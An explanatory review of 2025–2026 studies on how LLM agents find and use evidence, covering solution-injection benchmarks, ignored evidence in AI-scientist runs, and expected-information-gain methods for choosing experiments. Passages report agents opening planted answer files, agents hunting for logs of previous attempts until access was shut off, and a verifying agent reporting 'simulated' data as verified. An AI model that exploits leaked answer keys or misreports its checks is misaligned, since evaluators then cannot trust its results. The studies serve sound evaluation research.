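In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) modified three existing benchmarks by placing each task's complete solution where the agent would come across it, which they call solution injection. In Terminal-Bench, agents do command-line jobs such as processing files or administering a system, and in SWE-Bench Verified, they fix real bugs in open-source software. For both, the researchers put the solution in the agent's working directory as a file called solution.sh. In AppWorld, agents do everyday tasks, such as managing email, by sending commands to simulated apps, and the researchers added a command whose help entry states that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

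The researchers measured two rates. The discovery rate is the share of runs in which the solution appeared in the agent's context because of something the agent did, such as listing the directory. The interaction rate is the share of runs in which the agent opened, ran or called the solution. The researchers detected these interactions by searching the agent's commands for the solution's name.

Each agent tried every task ten times, so the researchers could also estimate the chance of at least one interaction in k tries. If c of n attempts at a task involved an interaction, that chance is

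1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. They average this over all tasks. An agent that opens the solution in 2 of 10 attempts has an interaction rate of 20% for one try and 78% for five.

| Benchmark | Model | Discovery rate | Interaction rate | Discoveries that led to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
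| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A, fine-tuned | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench | Command A, fine-tuned | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

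Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs. That is clearly true on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench two of the three models used the solution file in well over half of the runs in which they saw it.

The agents could use the solutions. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b normally solved 44.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks. It solved 55.9% when the solution was in the directory, and 81.7% when prompted to find the file and run it. On SWE-Bench, having a complete solution available raised its success rate by one percentage point.

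### What changes the interaction rate

Agents were less likely to interact with the solution when they had a file-editing tool as well as a command line. With gpt-oss-120b on SWE-Bench, the editor lowered the interaction rate from 17.4% to 11.3% in the Terminus scaffold and from 16.0% to 8.4% in SWE-agent. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that agents with an editor start editing straight away, while those without one have to look through the files first. Agents that opened the solution did so at about the same point in the run with or without the editor, so the editor seems to suppress the behaviour and not just delay it.

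On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b followed up 18% of its discoveries at low reasoning effort, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, the rate stayed near zero at all three settings.

Prompts had a smaller effect. With a basic prompt on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 23% of runs. An instruction to explore the environment first raised this to 29%, and a further instruction that "you must investigate every file you discovered" raised it to 37%. The researchers used this last prompt for their main Terminal-Bench results, so an agent that saw solution.sh in those runs and never opened it disobeyed an explicit instruction.

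The evidence about training is mixed. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning on successful runs from different kinds of task and compared them on AppWorld. The version trained on AppWorld tasks solved more of them on the first try than a version trained on a broad range of terminal tasks (44% against 35%), but it interacted with the solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). With ten tries per task, the broadly trained version solved slightly more. The researchers infer that narrow training reduces curiosity. On SWE-Bench, though, the version trained on software tasks interacted more than the one trained on terminal tasks (21.5% against 14.8%), based on one training run of each. The researchers also tried three ways of training the habit directly, including one that removed files in the middle of a run and later put them back, but none raised interaction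 rates.

### Ignoring the solution or declining to cheat

An agent might pass over a file called solution.sh because it learned in training to leave answer keys alone, as a person should during an exam. A low interaction rate would then be a sign of good conduct.

Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents that discovered the solution but didn't use it had deliberately refused to. They had GLM-4.7 read the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each time it saw the solution and assign the run to one of five categories. GLM-4.7 found no runs in which the agent suspected a trap, and on every benchmark it found that the agent preferred its own approach in at most 5% of these runs. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the reasoning never mentioned the solution.

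The five categories did not include one for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. GLM-4.7 would probably have grouped any agent that wrote this down with those that suspected a trap or preferred their own approach, and there were few of those. But in 45% of gpt-oss-120b's unused discoveries on Terminal-Bench, the agent mentioned the solution and then made no plan to use it. Some of these agents may have objected to using it without writing that down. A model could also have learned to skip leaked answers without reasoning about them.

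A test of file names provides better evidence. When the researchers put the solution in a file called README.md, gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, almost exactly the rate for solution.sh. Nobody would think it dishonest to open a README, so fear of cheating can't explain why agents left that file unopened. The researchers tried only names containing "solution" on SWE-Bench, and they did not vary the name on AppWorld, so the control is missing on AppWorld, where agents almost never used the solution. An AppWorld agent that sees a "solution" command among commands for email and music might reasonably think the test's builders left it there by mistake.

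In another experiment, the researchers interrupted gpt-oss-120b when it first saw solution.sh and asked it to reflect on whether anything it had seen could be relevant. The interaction rate rose from 37% to 53%. Many of the agents had probably not considered the file, although a cautious agent could have taken the question as permission. When the researchers directly ordered the agent to run the file, the rate was 95%, but this shows only that the agent could run it, because an order removes any reason for scruples.

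The paper also cites results on unmodified tasks, which contain no planted solution. The prompt that produced the most interaction was also the best one on the original Terminal-Bench, where it raised success from 40.0% to 44.5%. Telling agents to examine their surroundings evidently helps on such tasks. This doesn't show why agents leave a planted solution alone, since an agent that reads more files will both find more useful information and open more planted files. The editing tool lowered interaction but raised success on the original SWE-Bench, which conflicts with the paper's general claim that the most curious configurations perform best.

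The controls make inattention the more likely explanation on Terminal-Bench but do not settle what explains the AppWorld result. A cleaner test would present the same information innocently, perhaps as a colleague's notes on fixing the same bug, and tell the agent that it may use anything it finds. It would also credit an agent that reported the file but declined to use it. The current scoring does not distinguish that agent from one that never noticed the file.

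### Unused evidence in scientific work

Agents can ignore results they have gathered themselves, which raises no question of cheating. The figures on untested hypotheses and unused results at the start of this report come from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, which covers more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. The tasks include running molecular simulations, operating an atomic force microscope and identifying unknown ions in a solution. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, each in two simple scaffolds.

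They examined the reasoning in only about 620 of these runs, all from a scaffold in which the agent writes out its thinking before each action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled these runs in two passes. It first marked each message with a label such as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment or commitment to an answer. It then linked the messages with arrows, for example from a hypothesis to the experiment that tests it, or from a result to the hypothesis it contradicts. The researchers searched the resulting graphs for patterns. They counted evidence as ignored if no arrow led onward from it, and they counted an arrow from a refuted hypothesis to a revised one as refutation-driven revision.

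In some cases, agents did not act on evidence they had already found. One agent, trying to identify a compound, retrieved a list of 20 candidate structures that included the right one. It said it would go through them, but then guessed structures one by one without consulting the list. Another agent simulated the spectrum of its proposed compound and saw a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the experimental spectrum had a signal from three. It wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

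The headline figure of 68%, however, is easy to misread. As Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains, it is the share of tasks in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. Long runs will score badly on such a measure. If each result had an independent 10% chance of going unused, a run with 4 results would contain ignored evidence 34% of the time, and a run with 11 results would do so 69% of the time. The differences between models fit this pattern:

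| Share of runs containing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the agent never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A revision prompted by a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| No revision of any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best overall and called the most tools. It had the highest share of runs with unused evidence, but it also revised its beliefs most often. It would be wrong to conclude from the first row that gpt-oss-120b was the most attentive of the three. (A passage in the paper's appendix gives other figures for two of the models, but those in the table match the headline averages.)

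The labelling probably adds to the count of runs with ignored evidence. Claude had instructions to treat every tool output as evidence, including the output of routine steps such as copying a file. This may be why ignored evidence was most common in the procedural domains, at 82% of runs, and least common in those that required forming and testing hypotheses, at 60%. Claude read each run in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could have missed a link between a result and a much later use of it. It also had instructions to leave out any arrow it was unsure of. Human experts agreed with 96% of its labels on a sample of 25 runs, but they seem to have graded the arrows Claude drew, which would do little to reveal missing ones.

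The 26% figure for refutation-driven revision has a different weakness, because it is a share of all runs, and an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. The rate at which agents left a contradiction unresolved is more informative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, it was nearly a quarter of runs.

The researchers also tested whether a good start would help by beginning a new run with part of an earlier run of the same task and letting the agent continue from there. In a machine-learning task with a well-defined procedure, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. In identifying molecules, identifying ions and planning chemical syntheses, the success rate rose only when the agent received all but the last one or two steps.

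The researchers take this as evidence that the weakness lies in the model and that better context cannot fix it. But the first two steps of a chemical analysis may be mostly what the agent would have done anyway, and a run missing only its last two steps has nearly reached the answer. Replaying failed runs was more informative. With nearly all of a failed run in view, agents identifying molecules or ions succeeded at most 12% of the time, compared with at least 40% in the machine-learning task. These agents rarely overturned mistaken reasoning they had inherited, although in the ion task the replayed experiments also used up some of a limited sample.

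The researchers estimate that the choice of scaffold explained only 1.5% of the variation in success, while the model's reasoning ability explained 41.4%. They acknowledge that both of their scaffolds were plain loops. The result therefore provides little evidence about designs such as the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which are meant to change how an agent handles its hypotheses.

### Samples made up of failures

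Two studies from late 2026 seem to show that agents almost never act on evidence of their own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 runs by teams of agents on question-answering and programming tasks. In 68 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.

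All 95 runs in the sample had failed, so it excludes any run that succeeded because the agent noticed a contradiction and recovered from its error. Suppose 1,000 runs contain an error along with evidence against it. Agents use the evidence in 900 of them, and 890 of those succeed. They ignore it in the other 100, and 75 of those fail. Agents would then have ignored the evidence in 75 of the 85 failed runs, or 88%, even though they used it in 90% of all runs. Wang and colleagues also report 88%, and their figure could come from agents that usually use the evidence or from agents that hardly ever do.

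The figure is still useful to developers because it shows that most failures left something in the record that a second agent could have caught. In 29 of the runs, an agent or tool did flag a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem came back.

The study's findings about failed runs also have limits. Claude labelled the runs, and for 88 of them Wang and colleagues compared the step where Claude placed the original error with the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 59% of cases. No humans checked Claude's judgments about unused evidence. Claude also knew that each run had failed when it read it, and contradictions are easier to see in hindsight. In more than half of the 29 runs from one system, the model provider's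 content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then produced an answer that no agent had given. Some of those agents might have used the evidence if they had been able to continue. The runs also come from collections that other researchers published in 2025, so the agents are older than the study's date of November 2026 suggests.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, used newer models and counted successful runs as well. They removed information from the material given to an agent, added irrelevant content or inserted errors, but made sure the agent could still complete the task. Ten models each attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, in their original form and in twelve altered versions. The alterations lowered scores by an average of 22% on the first benchmark and 26% on the second. On the first, GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell by about 6%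 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 47%.

These drops measure general robustness, since irrelevant material is a distraction and not evidence that something is wrong. To see whether agents notice a problem, Xu and colleagues read 30 runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent never remarked that anything might be wrong in 27 of the runs, and it did not suspect that its inputs had changed in any of the 30. But they chose only runs in which the agent had solved the original task and failed the altered one, which excluded any run in which it noticed the problem and recovered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also had the largest drop on the first benchmark. The paper's claim that "agents rarely notice that their inputs are wrong" is much broader than 30 failed runs by one model can support.

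### Tests that count every run

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of solution injection with newer models, and it avoids both the selection problem and the question of cheating. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues took command-line tasks that an agent had solved and changed one thing that its solution relied on, for example by making the directory where it saved its work read-only. The goal stayed the same and was still achievable, but the old approach no longer worked, and nobody told the agent about the change.

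Average success across seven models fell from 84% to 53% on the largest of three task sets. A judge based on GPT-5.5 then read every run on the altered tasks, successful or not, and recorded how far the agent got:

| Share of runs on altered tasks in which the agent | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
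| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change equally often. After recognising it, GPT-5.5 nearly always revised its strategy, while Grok-4.20 did so only about three-fifths of the time. GPT-5.5 therefore behaved very differently from the agents in the solution-injection tests. Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to design the changes and kept only those it could overcome at least once, so the comparison probably favours it. Kimi-2.6 had no such advantage but solved as many of the altered tasks as GPT-5.5, about 75%.

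When the researchers described the change in the task instructions, models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. The remaining loss came from tasks that agents could not complete even when they knew what had changed. More reasoning effort helped some models considerably. GPT-5.4-mini solved 42% of the altered tasks at low effort and 62% at high effort, but Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium.

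An agent has to respond somehow to the error message from a read-only directory, so evidence it can safely ignore is a harder test. In *AgentPerturb*, the model Hunyuan-3-High lost only about 5 percentage points when the researchers removed a tool or added a fake one, but 21 points when they gave a working tool a false description. Xu and colleagues suggest that the drop was larger because a false description triggers no error. Each group had only about 20 cases, so the sizes of the drops are rough. Still, the pattern could explain why agents adapted fairly well to a read-only directory but ignored a complete solution, since ignoring it caused no error.

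Agents can also fail to use evidence because they never open it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, distinguished this from failures that happen after an agent finds the evidence. They built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, in which they knew the right answer and what each document supported. In one test, the user began by suggesting a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol then mostly stopped finding the evidence against the suggestion. Its searches turned up that evidence 41 percentage points less often than in runs with no suggestion, and its accuracy fell by 42 points. GLM-5's accuracy fell by 21 points even though its searches turned up the contrary evidence just as often, so it went wrong at a later stage. The suggestion made no detectable difference to Claude Opus 5.

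In another of their tests, the first search result supported a wrong answer. Claude Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in 58 runs and did not adopt the wrong answer in any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 runs and adopted the wrong answer in 69% of those. The agents could make only three searches or document requests, so they had little chance to resolve a conflict between two sources. But when Xiao and Yu supplied all the relevant documents at once, their order made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it seems to have handled the conflict worse when it had to gather the evidence itself. They also found that instructions could make agents open more contrary evidence and still leave them less accurate, so telling an agent to read both sides is not a dependable remedy.

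There is less evidence on the newest models. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tests whether agents give way more readily to a user who corrects a mistake than to one who only applies pressure. Only the GPT-6 models distinguished the two well. Engländer and colleagues ran solution injection on open-weight models released in 2025. The GPT-6 results only hint at how such newer models would do on that test, because a user's objection is much harder to overlook than a file in a directory.

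## How active learning chooses the next observation

Some of the agents in Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds never opened the document that supported the right answer, and they were allowed so few requests that a poor choice set them back a lot. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long studied how to make such choices well. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning because the learner picks its own data. The theory defines exactly what "the most useful next observation" means, so researchers can measure how far an agent's choices fall short.

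### Three ways to pick a query

In uncertainty sampling, the learner predicts the answer to every available query and picks the one with the least certain prediction. A spam filter that gives one email a 97% chance of being spam and another 52% would send the second to a person to label. In query by committee, the learner keeps several models that all fit the data so far and picks the query on which their predictions differ most.

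Expected information gain (EIG) measures how much a query should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the thing it wants to know. Let θ be that thing, x a query, y its answer, and H entropy, the average surprisal to expect. Then

EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − average over y of H[p(θ | y, x)]

The first term is the learner's uncertainty now, and the second is the uncertainty it expects to have left after hearing the answer. EIG is also the average Bayesian surprise that the learner expects from the query. An equivalent formula looks at the answers instead:

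EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − average over θ of H[p(y | θ, x)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the truth. Uncertainty sampling uses only the first term.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) traces the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 for comparing experiments. In 1992 David MacKay applied it to choosing training data for machine-learning models. A 2011 method called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) uses the second formula to find queries for which each model makes a confident prediction but the predictions conflict. *ATLAS* (2026) designs psychology experiments in much the same way. It simulates the behaviour that rival models predict in an experiment, and favours experiments in which each model assigns a much higher probability to its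 own simulated behaviour than to that of the other models.

### Four explanations for the lead

Suppose the agent investigating water filters has four explanations for the lead in the surveyed homes and thinks them equally likely:

- the cartridges are worn out;
- the filters fit badly, so water leaks past them;
- lead enters the water after the filter, from the tap;
- the survey's measuring kit is faulty and reads too high.

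The agent has four equally likely explanations, so its uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It could fit new cartridges properly and measure again with the same kit. The reading should drop if one of the first two explanations is right and stay high if one of the others is. Either result would leave two explanations, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the expected information gain is 1 bit.

The agent could instead measure the water with a different kit. Only the faulty-kit explanation predicts a lower reading, so the test has a one-in-four chance of identifying the cause. The other three times in four, three explanations remain, with log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 1.19 bits, down from 2 bits before the test, for an expected gain of 0.81 bits.

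Or it could toss a coin. It can't predict how the coin will land, but all four explanations give heads the same probability, so it would still have 2 bits of uncertainty afterwards.

| Query | Uncertainty about the result | Uncertainty if the truth were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit new cartridges | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Use a different kit | 0.81 bits | 0 bits | 0.81 bits |
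| Toss a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Fit new cartridges, but the result is wrong 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

Uncertainty sampling would rank the coin equal to the new cartridges and above the different kit. Query by committee can also overrate the coin if each model has to vote for heads or tails, because the votes may split by chance. If the models give probabilities instead, they all give 50%, so they don't disagree. The last row shows that a reliable test that splits the explanations unevenly can be better than an unreliable one that splits them in half.

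### Applying the calculation to language models

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, so twenty of them can distinguish about a million possibilities. This makes the game of 20 Questions a convenient test of whether language models ask good questions. Choudhury and colleagues' method, BED-LLM, repeats five steps:

1. The model lists possible answers, such as celebrities. Software discards any that the model judges inconsistent with what it has already learned, and gives the rest equal probability.
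2. The model proposes a varied set of questions.
3. For each question, the model predicts the reply it would get if each listed answer were the right one.
4. Software calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the best.
5. The reply joins the record, and the cycle starts again.

In their illustration, the player already knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century. The reply to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, which would drop to 0.17 if the player knew who the man was, so the question is worth 0.80 bits. A question about whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has an almost equally uncertain reply (0.89 bits), but knowing who he is would hardly help the player predict it, so that question is worth 0.01 bits.

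The researchers tested six models on animals, celebrities and things, with 100 targets each. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the success rates were:

| How the model chose its question | Average success |
|---|---|
| It simply wrote the next question | 30% |
| It reasoned first, then wrote the question | 40% |
| It picked from BED-LLM's candidate questions by its own judgement | 39% |
| Software picked the question with the most uncertain reply | 58% |
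| Software picked the question with the highest expected information gain | 71% |
| The same, but without discarding inconsistent answers in step 1 | 27% |

Success fell from 71% to 39% when the model made the final choice, so the models could write good questions but often failed to recognise them. The last row is more worrying, because it shows that the formula on its own did slightly worse than no calculation. Without the filter, models kept considering answers that earlier replies had ruled out. In a second test, about people's taste in films, choosing the question with the most uncertain reply did no better than letting the model ask what it liked. All six models are old now, and newer ones may need less help.

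*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the equivalent early test for choosing experiments. It has ten simulated settings, with tasks such as finding the source of a signal or learning how a person weighs money now against money later. Because the researchers wrote the simulations, they could calculate any experiment's expected information gain and compare the agent's choices with the best of 100 random experiments. Of the six models tested, GPT-4o came closest to that best experiment. Qwen-32B chose less informative experiments but predicted results well in some settings, which suggests that a model can be good at predicting results without being good at choosing experiments. Models often predicted better when they weren't told what the data were about. In some cases, a model with that information made a strong assumption and did not revise it after further experiments, much like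 the models that described the expected plot instead of the real one.

### Recent tests of experiment choice

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested whether ten models could work out which of 20 mechanisms drives a simulated chemical reaction. In each of five rounds, the model sets the starting concentrations of three substances. Software then returns noisy measurements and a score for how well each mechanism fits the data so far. Over 200 reactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 identified the mechanism more often than a fixed set of evenly spread experiments did. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 roughly matched the fixed set, and the other five models did worse. A program that chose experiments by approximate expected information gain beat all ten models, although it could simulate each mechanism before choosing and the models could not.

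Two language models also graded the agents' written reasoning. Almost all the agents updated their beliefs correctly, which is unsurprising because the software had already scored every mechanism. They differed in whether they could design an experiment to tell mechanisms apart. One agent saw that two mechanisms differed in whether the catalyst's activation was reversible, but then proposed adding more of the reaction's product, which had little to do with that difference. Across the ten models, grades for experiment design had a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine models to go through the reasoning steps explicitly, all nine wrote better predictions, but their accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

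When measurements are noisy, an agent must also choose between trying something new and repeating a promising measurement. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave agents 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, on an artificial landscape and on real protein data with the names scrambled. Because the aim is to find a good candidate rather than to learn as much as possible, a repeat is worthwhile only if it helps more than measuring a new candidate would. The agents are compared with a simple rule that tries small changes to its best candidate and repeats a set number of measurements.

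| | Repeats, artificial landscape | Value of final pick | Repeats, protein GB1 | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The best possible value is 8.76 on both. The researchers tuned the rule's number of repeats after seeing results, which the agents could not do. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead on the protein is uncertain. Even so, some agents repeated measurements to a striking degree. On the protein, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements.

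The three models that repeated measurements most seem to have run out of ideas about what to try, because giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats. A summary of their own readings barely helped. They also kept repeating measurements when every reading was exact, so excessive caution about noise does not explain the behavior. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem on the artificial landscape, where it often chose its winner based on one lucky reading.

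### Simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws

A model might choose good experiments in chemistry because it remembers chemistry. To rule this out, Rowstron and Chadha built five simulated worlds at ARIA, a British research funding agency, for *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). The worlds imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects, but each follows about five rules that differ from those on Earth. Their agent, Albert, uses the same model in several roles. One role proposes hypotheses and experiments, another picks which experiment to run or ends the inquiry, and a third runs the experiment. Albert relies on the model's judgement to choose and doesn't calculate expected gain.

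GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Each result is the best of three runs, and the scoring does not penalize false rules. Even so, recall does not easily explain the chemistry result.

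In early runs, some agents looked for logs left by previous attempts, so Rowstron and Chadha had to shut off access. The agents in the solution-injection tests mostly ignored a complete solution in plain view. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but stronger models evidently can look for useful evidence that nobody has mentioned.

A newer model has done much better in a related world. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the scaffold preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its own notes. At its highest reasoning effort, with its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Trying actions at random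 would be very unlikely to produce this result. However, the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so they do not test whether an agent can tell a real effect from noise.

Finding something that works is also easier than finding out why. In CausalGame, a 2026 benchmark, agents test drone designs in batches and refine them, but according to MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?*, they rarely work out why some drones survive.

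### Choosing what to read

An agent can treat opening a document as an experiment, using the title and abstract to predict what the document would report under each explanation. Another laboratory test of a new filter should show good results under all four explanations for the lead, so its expected gain is close to zero. A study that recorded the age of each cartridge would have a much higher expected gain. If ten news stories repeat one press release, the first may be informative, but after reading it the agent can predict the other nine.

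This also suggests how to handle conflicting sources. An agent that assumes every source is reliable has no explanation in which one of them is wrong, so it may blend their claims. If its possible explanations include faulty survey equipment, it can investigate the conflict, and the survey's methods section would be a good thing to read next.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested something close to this. They gave models a biological hypothesis, for instance that a drug raises the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells, and descriptions of 16 related experiments from published data. The model chose one experiment at a time based on its description, then saw the result.

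Random choices reduced uncertainty by 0.023 bits on the first pick. When Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models chose directly, the best reduced it by 0.062 bits. When the researchers explicitly calculated expected information gain, using a model they had trained to judge such evidence, the reduction was 0.131 to 0.155 bits. The trained model did no better than the others when asked to choose directly, so the larger reduction depended on the calculation as well as the training.

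The gap of about two and a half times probably overstates the calculation's advantage, because Igoe and colleagues used a closely related model to measure the reduction in uncertainty. In one of the three areas of biology, the calculation and the best untrained model were statistically tied. The researchers also measured how quickly belief in the correct conclusion rose, and there the calculation was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.

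They also compared the weight models gave each result with a ranking by biologists. In the drug data, every model underweighted results from other drugs that work the same way, and nearly all overweighted broad genome-wide summaries. Some models also reached different conclusions when the order of the evidence changed. An agent with these habits would probably read the review article before the closely related study.

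Literature agents that gather a pool of documents and then write don't make this kind of choice. An instruction such as "look for more surveys" also leaves most of the choice open. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) makes this point about laboratory work, where an instruction may omit the number of repeats and leave whoever carries it out to decide what the experiment is. An agent must specify a step before it can calculate the gain from it.

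### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule follows directly from the theory. The agent divides each query's expected information gain by the resources it would use, and stops when the highest ratio falls below a set threshold.

Another rule is to make an observation only if it could change a decision. Suppose a filter costs £30 and is worth £100 to a household if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Buying makes sense if the probability that it works is above 0.3. If an agent advising the household puts that probability at 0.9, and no source it could open would lower it below 0.6, the agent can stop reading. More reading might still be informative, but it would not change the advice. The rule applies only when the decision is known, and a scientist exploring a new phenomenon may not have a decision in mind.

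Both rules rely on the agent's own beliefs, so an overconfident agent stops too early. It expects to learn little from sources that might prove it wrong.

Rowstron and Chadha's second benchmark tests whether an agent knows when to stop experimenting, which most tests of experiment choice hide by fixing the number of steps in advance. The agent mixes 40 compounds to make the best material it can, and is penalized for each experiment after the first 15. When agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini's code often launched searches too large for the budget or the computer. When GPT-5.4 could carry general lessons from one attempt to the next, its average fell to 22.5 experiments. In one such run, it found a promising mixture, tested a few variations and submitted after 21 experiments. Neither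 writing code nor carrying lessons forward automatically improved scores much, where scores combine the material's quality with the penalty for extra experiments.

### Robot scientists

Laboratories used these ideas long before language models. Adam, a robot that Ross King's group built in Wales, investigated which yeast genes produce certain enzymes. It inferred candidate genes from a logical model of yeast metabolism, grew strains that lacked them, and compared their growth with its predictions. In 2004 the group tested a forerunner of Adam that chose experiments by weighing their cost against their power to eliminate hypotheses. This method cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. It saved so much partly because the problem was well defined, with a fixed list of genes and a clear prediction for each.

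King's next robot, Eve, searched for drugs. It tested some compounds from a library, fitted a model of how chemical structure relates to activity, and used the model to choose which compounds to test next, rather than testing the whole library.

In September 2026 Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a successor to Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers there have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, and that the system now studies yeast. It can identify biological questions, recommend experiments and evaluate the results, which goes beyond picking compounds from a library. Running this whole cycle doesn't show that the system chooses experiments well. Showing that would require comparing its choices with cheap and random ones, as King's group did in 2004.

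### Where the calculation goes wrong

Suppose that people in many of the surveyed homes drink from a second, unfiltered tap. None of the agent's four explanations includes this possibility, and all four predict that a visitor would find the filter in use. The expected information gain of a visit is therefore zero, although a visit would reveal the mistake at once. If the true hypothesis is missing from the list, the calculation can lead an agent to skip the observation that would reveal the omission.

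*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that fits several mathematical models to the data and picks experiments that should distinguish them. If even the best model predicts badly, a language model proposes new ones. After 15 experiments on one simulated enzyme, the system recovered the true law. On another, it settled on a curve that levels off, although the true reaction rate keeps rising. Its error there was 0.115, more than twice the maximum of 0.05 allowed for a pass, and a rival method passed. The system can check predictions only against the data it has, and experiments chosen to distinguish the models may never expose a fault they all share. Reserving part of the experiment budget for cases where every model makes the same prediction might help.

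Inaccurate probabilities can lead to poor choices of experiment even when the right hypothesis is on the list. Igoe and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at ranking true hypotheses above false ones, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. Every model they tested overreacted to evidence on average. One small model, answering without reasoning, changed its beliefs about eight times as much as the results justified. A model that overreacts will tend to overestimate how much it will learn from the next experiment, and may rank experiments wrongly.

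The best next observation also depends on which uncertainty the agent is trying to reduce. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits expected information gain into information about which kind of model is right and information about the parameter values within each model. An agent that maximises the total could use up its budget measuring exactly how fast cartridges wear out, without learning whether wear explains the lead.

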